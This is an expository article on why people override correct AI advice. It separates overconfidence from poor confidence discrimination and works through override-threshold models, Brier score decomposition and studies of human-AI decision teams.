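# Overconfidence and poor confidence discrimination as separate causes of harmful overrides of AI advice

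## Overriding an AI aid, and the two ways self-confidence misleads

An AI aid is a system that gives a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a program proposes a diagnosis from a scan, and a doctor decides what goes in the report. A person overrides the aid when their final answer differs from its recommendation. Some overrides catch a mistake by the aid. A harmful override replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong answer.

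The problem predates modern AI. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, undermining their potential benefit. They call such failures "disuse", and use "misuse" for relying on automation where that reliance is not warranted.

People who feel certain of an answer have little reason to replace it with an AI aid's, so misleading confidence can lead them to override good advice. Confidence can mislead by being too high on average, or by being no higher when a person is right than when they are wrong. A person can have either fault without the other, and the two need different remedies. Someone whose confidence is merely too high can require more confidence before overriding the aid. If confidence does not track correctness, overriding the aid may not be the better choice at any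 level of confidence.

### What an override can gain or lose

On any case the person's own answer is right or wrong, and so is the aid's. That gives four outcomes.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | They agree, and there is nothing to override | Keeping one's own answer is a helpful override |
| **Person wrong** | Keeping one's own answer is a harmful override | The final answer is wrong, whether or not the two wrong answers match |

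Overriding the aid changes the score only when either the person or the aid is right and the other is wrong. Each helpful override adds one right answer to the total the aid would have reached alone, and each harmful override takes one away. A person who always defers to the aid gets the aid's score, and a person who always keeps their own answer gets the score they would have had without the aid.

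When the aid is more accurate than the person, overriding it is worthwhile only if the results are better than those of always deferring, which takes no effort and already beats the person's unaided judgement. A person who is less accurate overall may still be better on some identifiable part of the cases, and if they overrule the aid only there, the pair will outscore the aid. However, using a mathematical model of AI-assisted decisions, Li and Steyvers (2025) find in *Beyond Accuracy* that a person who performs at chance should always defer, since they have nothing to add. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note that people and AI together do not always do better than one of them alone, and that the combination appears to help most when the two are about equally accurate.

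This analysis measures only accuracy. If a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, the same logic applies to expected harm instead, and the best policy may change.

### Confidence, and what can be wrong with it

Here, self-confidence means the probability a person gives, before seeing the aid's answer, that their own answer is right. Agreement from the aid tends to raise confidence and disagreement tends to lower it, so a rating given afterwards mixes the person's judgement with the aid's.

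Overconfidence bias is the amount by which a person's mean self-confidence exceeds their accuracy. Someone who feels 85% sure on average and gets 60% right has a bias of 25 percentage points. Calibration is a stricter standard because confidence must match accuracy at every level. For example, 80% of the answers a person gives with 80% confidence should be right. A person can have no bias on average and still be badly calibrated if overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others.

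Confidence discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A common measure is the type 2 AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that the person was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 0.5 means that their confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance. "Type 2" refers to the task of judging one's own answers, and "type 1" to the task of answering.

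Psychologists who study metacognition, people's judgement of their own thinking, use different terms. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call over- or underconfidence "metacognitive bias" and confidence discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". They list discrimination, reliability and the confidence-accuracy correlation as synonyms for sensitivity, and calibration as a synonym for bias, so an author who reports good "calibration" may mean only that average confidence matched average accuracy.

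The override threshold is the level of self-confidence above which a person overrules the aid. Few people could put a number on their threshold, but anyone who follows the aid when unsure and overrules it when sure behaves as if they had one.

### Two readers and one aid

Suppose two people read the same 100 scans and choose one of five diagnoses for each. An AI aid also reads the scans and gets 70 right, and it is equally accurate whether a reader feels sure or has doubts. Each reader states how confident they are in their diagnosis before seeing the aid's answer.

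| Reader | Stated confidence | Scans | Right | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| A | 75% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| B | 75% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| B | 45% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Both readers are right on 60 of 100 scans. Reader A's mean confidence is 85%, a bias of 25 points. Reader B's is 60%, which matches B's accuracy, so B has no bias. But A has better discrimination, with a type 2 AUC of about 0.71. B's is 0.5 because B is right equally often with high and low confidence.

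Each reader now keeps their own answer whenever their stated confidence exceeds 70%, the aid's accuracy. This would be the right rule if their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Reader A's confidence is above 70% on every scan, so A never takes the aid's advice and scores 60. Reader B keeps 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and accepts the aid's answer on the other 50, of which 35 are right, and so scores 65. Both would have scored 70 by always accepting the aid's answer.

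Reader A's loss comes from the familiar problem of expert overconfidence. Reader B's is less obvious, because B's mean confidence matches B's accuracy. B is overconfident by 15 points on one half of the scans and underconfident by 15 on the other, so the errors cancel in the average. B's overrides are still harmful. If the aid's errors are independent of B's within each half, then on the 50 scans where B sticks with B's own answer, B corrects 9 of the aid's errors but replaces 14 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

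Suppose next that each reader learns their actual hit rates and uses those in place of the stated numbers. Reader A learns that they are right 80% of the time when they say "95%" and 40% of the time when they say "75%". The aid is right 70% of the time, so A now overrules it only in the "95%" group and scores 40 plus 35, or 75. Reader B learns that they are right 60% of the time at both levels, stops overruling the aid, and scores 70. The correction helps both readers, but B does no better than the aid alone.

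Moving the threshold does the same work as correcting the confidence:

| Override threshold | Reader A scores | Reader B scores |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 60 | 60 |
| From 45% to just under 75% | 60 | 65 |
| From 75% to just under 95% | 75 | 70 |
| 95% or above (never overrides) | 70 | 70 |

Some confidence thresholds let A do better than always deferring. None do for B, whose best threshold is any that B's confidence never exceeds, which means always deferring. A threshold can only separate cases by confidence, but B's hit rate is the same above and below it, and lower than the aid's in both groups. The same reasoning applies beyond this example.

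Even Reader A, whose threshold is in the right place, still makes harmful overrides. If we again assume independent errors, A's 50 overrides in the top group include 12 helpful ones and 7 harmful ones. Making helpful overrides means making some harmful ones too, so we can learn little about a person from the number of harmful overrides unless we also know the number of helpful ones.

Fleming and Lau give an example they call contrived, which is more extreme than Reader A. A person is right 60% of the time and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. This person is overconfident by 26 points, yet their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If they worked with the same aid and kept only answers above 70% confidence, they would keep all their answers and score 60. With a threshold of 85%, they would keep the 60 right answers and pass the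 40 wrong ones to the aid, which would get 28 of them right, for a score of 88.

The example makes the strong assumption that the aid is equally accurate whatever the reader's confidence. Without it, Reader B's overrides may help. Suppose the aid is right on only 25 of the 50 scans where B states 75%, and on 45 of the other 50. The aid still gets 70 right in all, but B's original rule now gets 30 plus 45, or 75. B's confidence still carries no information about B's own answers, but it happens to pick out the scans on which the aid is weak. The value of an override depends on the gap between the person's hit rate and the aid's on the cases in question, and discrimination matters so much because it is usually the part of that gap the person can perceive.

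### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction first took a precise form in weather forecasting. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and what then happens. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into the uncertainty of the events themselves, the reliability of the forecasts (what others call calibration) and their resolution, which is the forecaster's counterpart of discrimination. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains that a forecaster is "uninformed", with a resolution of zero, if an event follows equally often whatever probability the forecaster states. Reader B is such a forecaster, yet B's Brier score of 0.2625 is slightly better than A's 0.2725, since lower is better. Zhu and Ebert, in a note on checking forecasts, explain that statistical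 adjustment can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Fleming and Lau tie Murphy's terms to the psychology of metacognition, where researchers had often used simple correlations between confidence and accuracy that mix bias with sensitivity. They also note that sensitivity depends on skill, because someone who answers at chance is right only by luck and so cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

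Research on automation has also studied self-confidence, by asking when operators hand control to a machine. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John D. Lee (1992) ran four experiments in which people managed a simulated pasteurization plant that they could run by hand or through three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model based on these ratings and each person's standing lean towards or away from automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. This is strong evidence that people weigh self-confidence against trust, though the personal leanings account for some of the fit, and the model does not show whether operators chose well. Lee and See cite a later paper on the subject, by Lee and Neville Moray (1994),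 for the idea that trust can match a machine's abilities or fail to. Lee and See use two terms from forecasting to describe this match. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with the automation's ability. An override also depends on people's judgement of themselves, which can be assessed for calibration and resolution in the same way.

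Lee, Pruitt and colleagues apply the distinction to advice from AI. They argue that an AI system should report how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and that without reasonable sensitivity of this kind its confidence would be of little help to the person receiving it. Their article presents no new data, but it draws on experiments in which pairs of people made joint decisions about faint images. Pairs gained more from pooling their judgements when their confidence discriminated better. Li and Steyvers also focus on the AI's confidence. In their model, the person accepts the AI's answer once its confidence passes a "switch-point", the level at which the AI becomes as likely to be right as the person. This is the override threshold expressed in terms of the AI's confidence. To find it, Li and Steyvers assume that the person is perfectly calibrated, so their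 model cannot represent Reader A or Reader B. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* examines the person's own confidence, using two experiments on judging moving dots to test whether people with better metacognitive sensitivity, or less bias, make better use of advice.

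## What decision theory says about thresholds

In the two-reader example, each reader had two levels of confidence, so a short table could list every threshold. Real confidence takes many values, so a general answer needs a model. The simplest model covers tasks with two options, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. When the person and the aid disagree on such a task, exactly one of them is right, and the model only has to describe these disagreements.

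Let p be the share of disagreements in which the person is right. If the aid is the better judge, p is below one half. Suppose a person is right on 60% of cases, an aid is right on 77.8%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 44% of cases, and the person is right in 30% of those, so p = 0.3.

The person states a confidence x before seeing the aid's answer. Among the disagreements the person gets right, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m₁ and standard deviation s. Among those they get wrong, x follows a normal distribution with mean m₀ and the same standard deviation. The measure of confidence discrimination is d = (m₁ − m₀)/s, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If d is 0, the person is just as confident when wrong as when right. Li and Steyvers convert d to a type 2 AUC with the formula Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal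 distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. A d of 1.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.86, and a d of 0.3 to an AUC of 0.58.

### The best threshold

The person overrules the aid when x is above a threshold t and accepts its answer otherwise. The final answer is right if the person is right and x is above t, or if the aid is right and x is at or below t. Adding the two gives the accuracy on disagreements:

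A(t) = p Φ((m₁ − t)/s) + (1 − p) Φ((t − m₀)/s)

The score A(t) is 1 − p when t is so high that the person never overrules the aid, and p when t is so low that the person always does.

To find the best t, imagine raising it by a sliver. The person stops overriding on answers that sit exactly at t. This loses right answers in proportion to p f₁(t) and saves right answers in proportion to (1 − p) f₀(t), where f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the two curves. At the best threshold the loss and the saving balance:

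f₁(t)/f₀(t) = (1 − p)/p

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a confidence of t is among the person's right answers than among their wrong ones. When p is 0.3, the right side is 7/3, or about 2.33. By Bayes' rule, the equation picks out the confidence at which the person and the aid are equally likely to be right, given that they disagree. For two normal curves with the same spread, the ratio at confidence x is

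f₁(x)/f₀(x) = exp[((m₁ − m₀)/s²)(x − (m₀ + m₁)/2)]

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

t∗ = (m₀ + m₁)/2 + [s²/(m₁ − m₀)] ln((1 − p)/p)

This is a maximum because the ratio rises with x whenever m₁ is above m₀, so raising the threshold is a net gain below t∗ and a net loss above it. The first term is the midpoint between the two means, which is the best threshold for a person who wins half the disagreements. The second term raises the threshold for a person who loses most of them, and raises it more when discrimination is poor.

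With p = 0.3, s = 1 and m₀ = 0, always deferring scores 70.0% on disagreements. The best threshold for a person with d = 1.5 is 0.75 + 0.847/1.5 = 1.315, which gives a score of 80.6%. In 100 disagreements, this person makes on average 17.2 helpful overrides and 6.6 harmful ones, and accepts the aid's answer in the other 76. Over all cases, including the 56% on which person and aid agree, this person scores 82.5%, compared with 77.8% for the aid alone.

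When a task has more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Overriding the AI neither helps nor hurts in those cases, so the formula for t∗ still holds if p is the share of cases the person gets right among those that exactly one of them gets right.

### Shifting or stretching the confidence scale

Suppose the person becomes overconfident and adds a constant b to every rating. Both means rise by b and s stays the same. In the formula for t∗, the midpoint rises by b and the second term doesn't change, because it depends on the means only through their difference. The best threshold therefore rises by exactly b. The means and the threshold enter the accuracy formula only as m₁ − t and t − m₀, which stay the same when all three rise by b, so the best attainable accuracy doesn't change.

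The result holds for any strictly increasing function g, not just for adding a constant. Suppose a person reports g(x) where they used to report x. Since g preserves the order of the ratings, g(x) is above g(t) exactly when x is above t, so a threshold of g(t) on the new scale selects the same cases as t did on the old one. Thresholds can therefore produce exactly the same sets of overrides as before, and the best set scores the same. This argument does not depend on the normal curves. It applies to a switch from percentages to odds, and to a person who inflates mild confidence into near-certainty, provided that they still give higher numbers to the answers they were surer of. The type 2 AUC does not change either, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

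So overconfidence of this sort doesn't lower the score of a person who moves the threshold to match, but it can greatly lower the score of one who doesn't. If the person with d = 1.5 adds one unit to every rating and keeps the threshold at 1.315, they overrule the aid in 53 of 100 disagreements, up from 24. They make 26.5 helpful overrides and 26.4 harmful ones, and their score falls to 70.1%, almost exactly what they would get by always deferring. Moving the threshold to 2.315 restores their score to 80.6%. With two units of overconfidence and the old threshold, the score drops to 46.8%.

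Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence here because the aid is the better judge. A person who subtracts one unit from their confidence and keeps the threshold at 1.315 scores 75.5%. Too little confidence pushes them towards always deferring, which scores 70%, while too much pushes them towards always keeping their own answer, which scores 30%. Overconfidence would do less damage if the person were the better judge.

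### When no threshold beats always deferring

Overriding at a confidence level x gains p f₁(x) right answers and loses (1 − p) f₀(x), so it helps on balance only if the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) exceeds (1 − p)/p. If the ratio doesn't exceed this value at any confidence level, no override is expected to help, and neither a threshold nor any other rule based only on the person's confidence can do better than always deferring.

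The converse also requires the likelihood ratio to rise steadily with confidence. In that case, a threshold just below the first level that clears the bar will beat always deferring. Otherwise, a threshold may not help even if some middle level clears the bar, because the person would also override the advice at every higher level. This could happen with someone who is often wrong when completely certain.

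At d = 0 the two curves coincide and the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere. Anyone who loses more than half of their disagreements with the aid should then always defer, and this is exact. But confidence can carry real information and still fail the test, especially if people rate it in a few steps. Suppose a person's ratings in disagreements fall as follows, again with p = 0.3:

| Rating | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
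|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55% | 25% | 2.20 |
| Medium | 35% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Low | 10% | 35% | 0.29 |

The type 2 AUC on these cases is 0.69, well above chance, but no rating reaches 2.33. If the person overrules the aid only when their confidence is high, they make 16.5 helpful and 17.5 harmful overrides per 100 disagreements, and score 69%.

Clinical psychologists faced the same problem with diagnostic tests, which can separate two groups of patients better than chance and still produce more mistakes than assigning everyone to the more common group. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone. For a person with an AI aid, always deferring is equivalent to assigning everyone to the more common group.

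The normal model never quite reaches this point when d is above 0. The likelihood ratio grows without limit as confidence rises, so there is always a level of confidence high enough to justify an override. With d = 0.3, that level is 2.97, almost three standard deviations above the mean for wrong answers. The person's confidence passes it in about one disagreement in 465, and they score 70.01%, which is one more right answer per 10,000 disagreements than if they always deferred. In practice, this person should always defer. If they used 1.315, the best threshold for someone with d = 1.5, they would make 4.7 helpful overrides and 6.6 harmful ones per 100 disagreements and score 68.1%.

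| d | Type 2 AUC | Best threshold | Score at best threshold | Score at 1.315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | None (always defer) | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 2.97 | 70.01% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.94 | 70.4% | 69.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.31 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 86.1% | 86.0% |

When discrimination (d) is 1 or higher, the best threshold barely changes as d increases, and people who misjudge their own discrimination lose almost nothing. When d is below about 0.5, the gain is nearly zero, and using a threshold that suits other people does harm.

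The bar also depends on how good the aid is. If the person with the three-step ratings has a weaker aid and wins 45% of the disagreements, the bar falls from 2.33 to 1.22. A high rating then clears it, and overriding on high ratings raises the score from 55% to 66%. A stronger aid raises the bar and reduces the gain from overriding. At p = 0.1, a person with d = 1.5 can improve on always deferring by only 1.2 points, compared with 10.6 points at p = 0.3. A person may therefore need to stop overriding when the aid improves, even if their self-knowledge has not changed.

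### Discrimination on the cases that matter

In this model, d measures how well a person's confidence separates disagreements where the person is right and the aid is wrong from those where the aid is right and the person is wrong. Psychologists usually measure discrimination over all of a person's answers instead. The two measures match if the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's confidence, but they can differ if the same cases are hard for both.

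Suppose a person is highly confident on 1,000 easy cases and has little confidence on 1,000 hard ones. The aid is more accurate than the person in both groups, and the person's errors are independent of the aid's within each group.

| Cases | Person right | Aid right | Only the person right | Only the aid right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy, high confidence | 900 | 950 | 45 | 95 |
| 1,000 hard, low confidence | 550 | 700 | 165 | 315 |

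Over all 2,000 answers, the person's type 2 AUC is 0.72, so their confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. But most of their correct high-confidence answers were ones the aid also got right. When the two disagree, the person is right 32% of the time with high confidence and 34% with low confidence, and the AUC is 0.49. This person should therefore always defer to the aid.

The same table shows the limits of a claim in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), which equates high metacognitive sensitivity with a high chance of being right when confident. According to the article, this should help people correct an algorithm insofar as they have cues to when the algorithm may be wrong. That condition matters because the person in the table is right 90% of the time when confident but has no such cue.

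Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a reason to expect the problem to be common. They argue that if the two parties tend to fail on the same cases, disagreements come disproportionately from cases on which neither has strong evidence, leaving little confidence to act on. In the table, 77% of the disagreements fall on the hard cases, which make up half of all cases. Their formula for the best accuracy a team can reach is less reliable than this argument. When errors are independent and confidence does not discriminate at all, the formula predicts that the team will remove half of the better party's errors, but the exact calculation gives no gain.

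*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to analyse experiments that also starts from disagreements. It defines a person's reliance on the aid as the share of disagreements in which they take its answer. It then compares the person's score with two scores for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information: the best score possible, and the best score possible while taking the aid's answer exactly as often as the person did. The gap between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss. The gap between the second ideal score and the person's score is the discrimination loss.

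Suppose the information in each case would support a d of 1.5, so that the ideal score is 80.6%. The person with d = 1.5 and one unit of overconfidence scores 70.1%. Their whole shortfall is reliance loss, because they overrule the aid too often but choose the best cases to overrule. The person with d = 0.3 and a threshold of 1.315 scores 68.1%. They accept the aid's answer in 89% of disagreements, and an ideal decision-maker who accepted it equally often would score about 78%. Roughly 3 points of their shortfall are therefore reliance loss, and 10 are discrimination loss. Discrimination loss includes any failure to notice from the case itself that the aid is likely to be wrong, as well as poor discrimination in the person's own confidence.

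### When overconfidence destroys discrimination

The invariance proof requires that people still give higher ratings to the answers they were surer of. This can fail when confidence rises to the top of the rating scale, because answers that used to have different ratings then share the same one, and no threshold can separate them.

If the confidence scale ends at 2, the limit hardly matters for the earlier person with d = 1.5 when they have no bias, because their best threshold of 1.315 is below the top. With one unit of overconfidence, the best threshold would be 2.315, which is above the top of the scale. The best available policy is then to overrule the aid only at the top rating, which scores 79.6%. With two units, the person gives the top rating to 93% of their right answers and half of their wrong ones. The likelihood ratio at that rating is 1.87, below the required 2.33, and it is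 even lower at every other rating. The best policy is therefore to always defer, which scores 70.0%.

This person began with good discrimination and lost the use of it through bias alone. A researcher who measured both would find high overconfidence and weak discrimination, and might mistake them for separate faults. Raising the threshold alone would not help in this case, but a scale with more room at the top, or a request to spread ratings out, might recover the differences in confidence if the person still feels them.

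### Who can move the threshold

In theory, an overconfident person can easily correct for the bias by moving their threshold, but they have to know that it needs moving. They don't notice that their confidence is inflated, so they overrule the aid at a level of confidence that has always seemed sensible. The bias can't be detected from their confidence ratings alone, because an unbiased person with easier cases could give the same ratings.

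An observer can find the right threshold using only the person's confidence ratings, the aid's answers and the outcomes. For each rating, the observer calculates the share of disagreements in which the person was right, and advises the person to overrule the aid only at ratings where that share is above half. Few records are large enough for a precise estimate. With 50 disagreements at a given rating, the standard error of the share is about 7 percentage points.

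Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did something similar with records of 145 people who had classified distorted images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They replaced each rating with the person's actual accuracy at that rating, and did the same for the confidence of 20 versions of image-recognition models. They then used a statistical rule to choose whichever answer had the higher figure. The accuracy of these simulated teams correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy their theory predicted. They drew the accuracy figures and the test cases from the same 200 images per person, which inflates the result. No participant had to decide whether to trust the model, so the study shows what an outside observer could extract from people's ratings, but not whether people would act on the model's advice.

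They add that discrimination, unlike calibration, is hard to improve without changing the agent that produces the confidence. That would mean retraining an AI model or giving a person new skill or information.

### When the aid's confidence varies

The theoretical model of Li and Steyvers is the mirror image of the one above. The aid's confidence varies from case to case, and the person's confidence stays at a constant level, c, which is also their accuracy. On the log-odds scale, where logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), the aid's confidence follows a normal curve with mean μ₁ when it is right and μ₀ when it is wrong, both with standard deviation σ. If θ is the aid's accuracy, the switch-point, above which the person should take the aid's answer, is on that scale

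(μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀)] [logit(c) − logit(θ)]

If the roles are swapped, so that the person's confidence varies and the aid is right at a constant rate, this becomes the formula for t∗. In the running example, the aid's accuracy of 77.8% has a logit of 1.253, and the person's 60% has a logit of 0.405. The difference is 0.847, which equals ln((1 − p)/p) for p = 0.3, so the threshold is again 1.315. This holds whenever the person's and the aid's errors are independent, because the person's odds of being right when the two disagree are then their own odds of being right divided by the aid's.

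Once the two readers knew their actual hit rates, they followed this rule and overruled the aid only where their own rate was higher. The person with d = 0.3 needs such extreme confidence because they start from 60%, and only a very rare feeling of certainty raises their hit rate above 77.8%.

Li and Steyvers also derive the accuracy of the pair over all cases:

c[θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

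With the roles swapped, the formula gives 82.5% for the running example, the same figure as before. It also produces an "inversion scenario", in which the less accurate partner makes the better team. A person who is right 70% of the time alone and has a d of 0.3 brings the pair's accuracy to 78.0%, while a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has a d of 1.5 brings it to 82.5%.

They then let the person's confidence vary as well and average over its distribution, still assuming that the person combines everything optimally. They describe the result as an upper bound on what people achieve. When both the person's and the aid's confidence vary, the person should use a separate override threshold for each level of the aid's confidence, with higher thresholds when the aid is more confident.

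### Calibrated confidence that still misleads

This suggests having the aid state a calibrated confidence and letting people weigh it against their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this can fall short even if the person is rational. In their model, the aid and the person each state their confidence that something is true, such as that a patient has a disease, and the person then decides whether to treat. They call a person rational if more confidence from either side never changes a decision to treat into a decision not to. In some situations, every rational policy is worse than the best possible one, even though the aid's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true probability.

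The proof uses a small construction with three levels of confidence on each side. The table below shows it with illustrative probabilities of 80% and 20%. Each filled cell represents one sixth of the patients and gives the share of them who have the disease.

| Person's confidence | Aid's confidence 40% | Aid's confidence 50% | Aid's confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | none |
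| Low | 20% | none | none |

The aid is calibrated because the average of each column matches its heading. The person's confidence is informative too, since the disease is present in 20% of patients at low confidence, 50% at medium and 60% at high. If a right decision scores one point and a wrong one nothing, the best policy treats the patients in the three 80% cells and is right 80% of the time. Under that policy, when the aid's confidence is 50%, the person should treat if their own confidence is medium and refuse if it is high. A sensible person would not do this without a long record of outcomes. The best policy that never switches from treating to refusing as confidence rises is right 70% of the time. The person alone and the aid alone are each right 60% of the time.

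The aid's 50% is an average over two groups of patients that only the person can tell apart. As with the easy and hard cases, neither the person's confidence nor the aid's is enough on its own.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an aid's confidence human-aligned if the true probability never falls when both parties' confidence rises. Under perfect alignment, some rational policy is also the best possible one. If the probability can fall by at most α, the best rational policy scores at most 2.5α below the best possible one on the scoring above. They also prove that an aid is aligned if it is calibrated separately at each level of the person's confidence, a property called multicalibration. In the table, the aid would replace its 50% with 80% for patients where the person's confidence is medium and with 20% where it is high. With similar corrections to the 40% column, the person could do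 as well as possible simply by following the aid's new figures. This requires the aid to learn the person's confidence before stating its own, and its designers need outcomes for every combination of the two confidence levels.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this kind of misalignment in 15,063 recorded predictions by 471 people on four tasks. They found almost none in a task about recognising US cities and the most in one about guessing people's income from census data. People with advice did better than the aid alone only in the cities task. The tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers urged caution about this finding until someone ran an experiment.

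In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the aid's confidence and could revise. In three groups the aid was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points.

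Those groups saw different cards, though, so something other than alignment may have contributed. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its players saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with the aid's confidence multicalibrated to their own. Their rate of best guesses was only about 2 points higher, and the evidence for an improvement was weak in the rounds where their first guess had been wrong. The correction removed a little under half of the largest alignment error, and the researchers expect a more thorough correction to help more. So far, the result gives the remedy modest support.

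Alignment also affects whether people could learn the right thresholds from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment the best policy is a threshold on the aid's confidence for each level of the person's. A learner who doesn't know this has to find the right decision for every combination of the two confidence levels, and their unavoidable losses grow with the number of combinations. A learner who looks only for thresholds can avoid the part of the loss that comes from the number of levels the aid uses. The researchers tested algorithms of both kinds on records from the card game and the four earlier tasks, with each algorithm learning one decision at a time. Those that searched for thresholds lost less in every data set except the census task, even though none of the data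 were perfectly aligned. People may learn less efficiently than these algorithms. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, whereas a doctor who withholds a treatment may never find out whether it would have worked.

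## Measuring the two failures and designing a study that separates them

A person who overrules an AI aid too often may need a higher override threshold, or there may be no threshold that would help. To tell which, a researcher has to estimate how well the person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Psychologists have many measures for this, but nearly all of them also change with other things, such as question difficulty.

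### Bias and the Brier score

Overconfidence bias is mean confidence minus accuracy, and mean confidence is the easier of the two to measure. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 volunteers played a 40-question perception game 15 times over eight weeks. The consistency of each person's mean confidence across games was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy is noisier. If someone whose true accuracy is 75% answers 50 questions, their measured accuracy has a standard error of 6 percentage points, and each point gained by luck lowers their measured bias by one point.

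A bias of zero can also hide errors that cancel, as Reader B's do. The Brier score avoids this by squaring each gap before averaging, and Murphy's partition splits it like this:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping the answers by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, so a lower number is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the person's overall accuracy. Both averages weight each group by its number of answers. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy.

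Reader A's hit rate is 15 points below stated confidence on half the scans and 35 points below on the other half, so reliability is (0.15² + 0.35²)/2 = 0.0725. A's two hit rates, 80% and 40%, are each 20 points from the overall 60%, so resolution is 0.20² = 0.04.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0725 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.04 | 0 |
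| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2725 | 0.2625 |
| Type 2 AUC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

B has the better Brier score, but B's confidence is useless for deciding when to override an aid that is equally accurate on all the scans. A's score is worse because of poor reliability, which relabelling can fix. Replacing A's "95%" and "75%" with 80% and 40% would lower A's Brier score to 0.20. Replacing both of B's ratings with 60% would lower B's score only to 0.24, because B has no resolution to subtract. A hospital that used Brier scores to decide who may overrule the aid would wrongly choose B over A.

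Chance inflates measured resolution. When a confidence level contains few answers, its hit rate can differ from overall accuracy by luck, and squaring makes every such difference add to measured resolution. If a person with no discrimination and overall accuracy a spreads N answers over K confidence levels, their measured resolution will average a(1 − a)(K − 1)/N. For someone who gets 60% of 100 scans right and uses an 11-point scale, that is 0.024, more than half of Reader A's true resolution of 0.04.

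### Measures of confidence discrimination

A constant bias in people's confidence doesn't affect the type 2 AUC, but the AUC does change with their skill at the task. As Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, people guess more often on harder tasks, and more guessing lowers the AUC.

Signal detection theory, the standard model of two-choice judgements, shows how large this effect is. It treats each item as a noisy reading on a scale, with a higher average for one kind of item than for the other. The distance between the two averages in standard deviations, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures skill at the task, unlike the d of the threshold model, which measures confidence discrimination. A person with no bias towards either answer is right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and 84% of the time at a d′ of 2. If their confidence follows their reading perfectly, rising with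 its distance from the midpoint, their type 2 AUC is 0.66 at a d′ of 1 and 0.80 at a d′ of 2. Giving the same person items easy enough to raise their d′ from 1 to 2 therefore raises their AUC by 0.14 with no change in their self-knowledge.

Mixing easy and hard items raises the AUC too. The person with 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard cases had an AUC of 0.72, though their confidence only distinguished easy cases from hard ones. Researchers who want a pure measure of self-knowledge count this as contamination, but telling easy cases from hard ones can help people decide when to override the aid, if the aid stays accurate on the hard cases.

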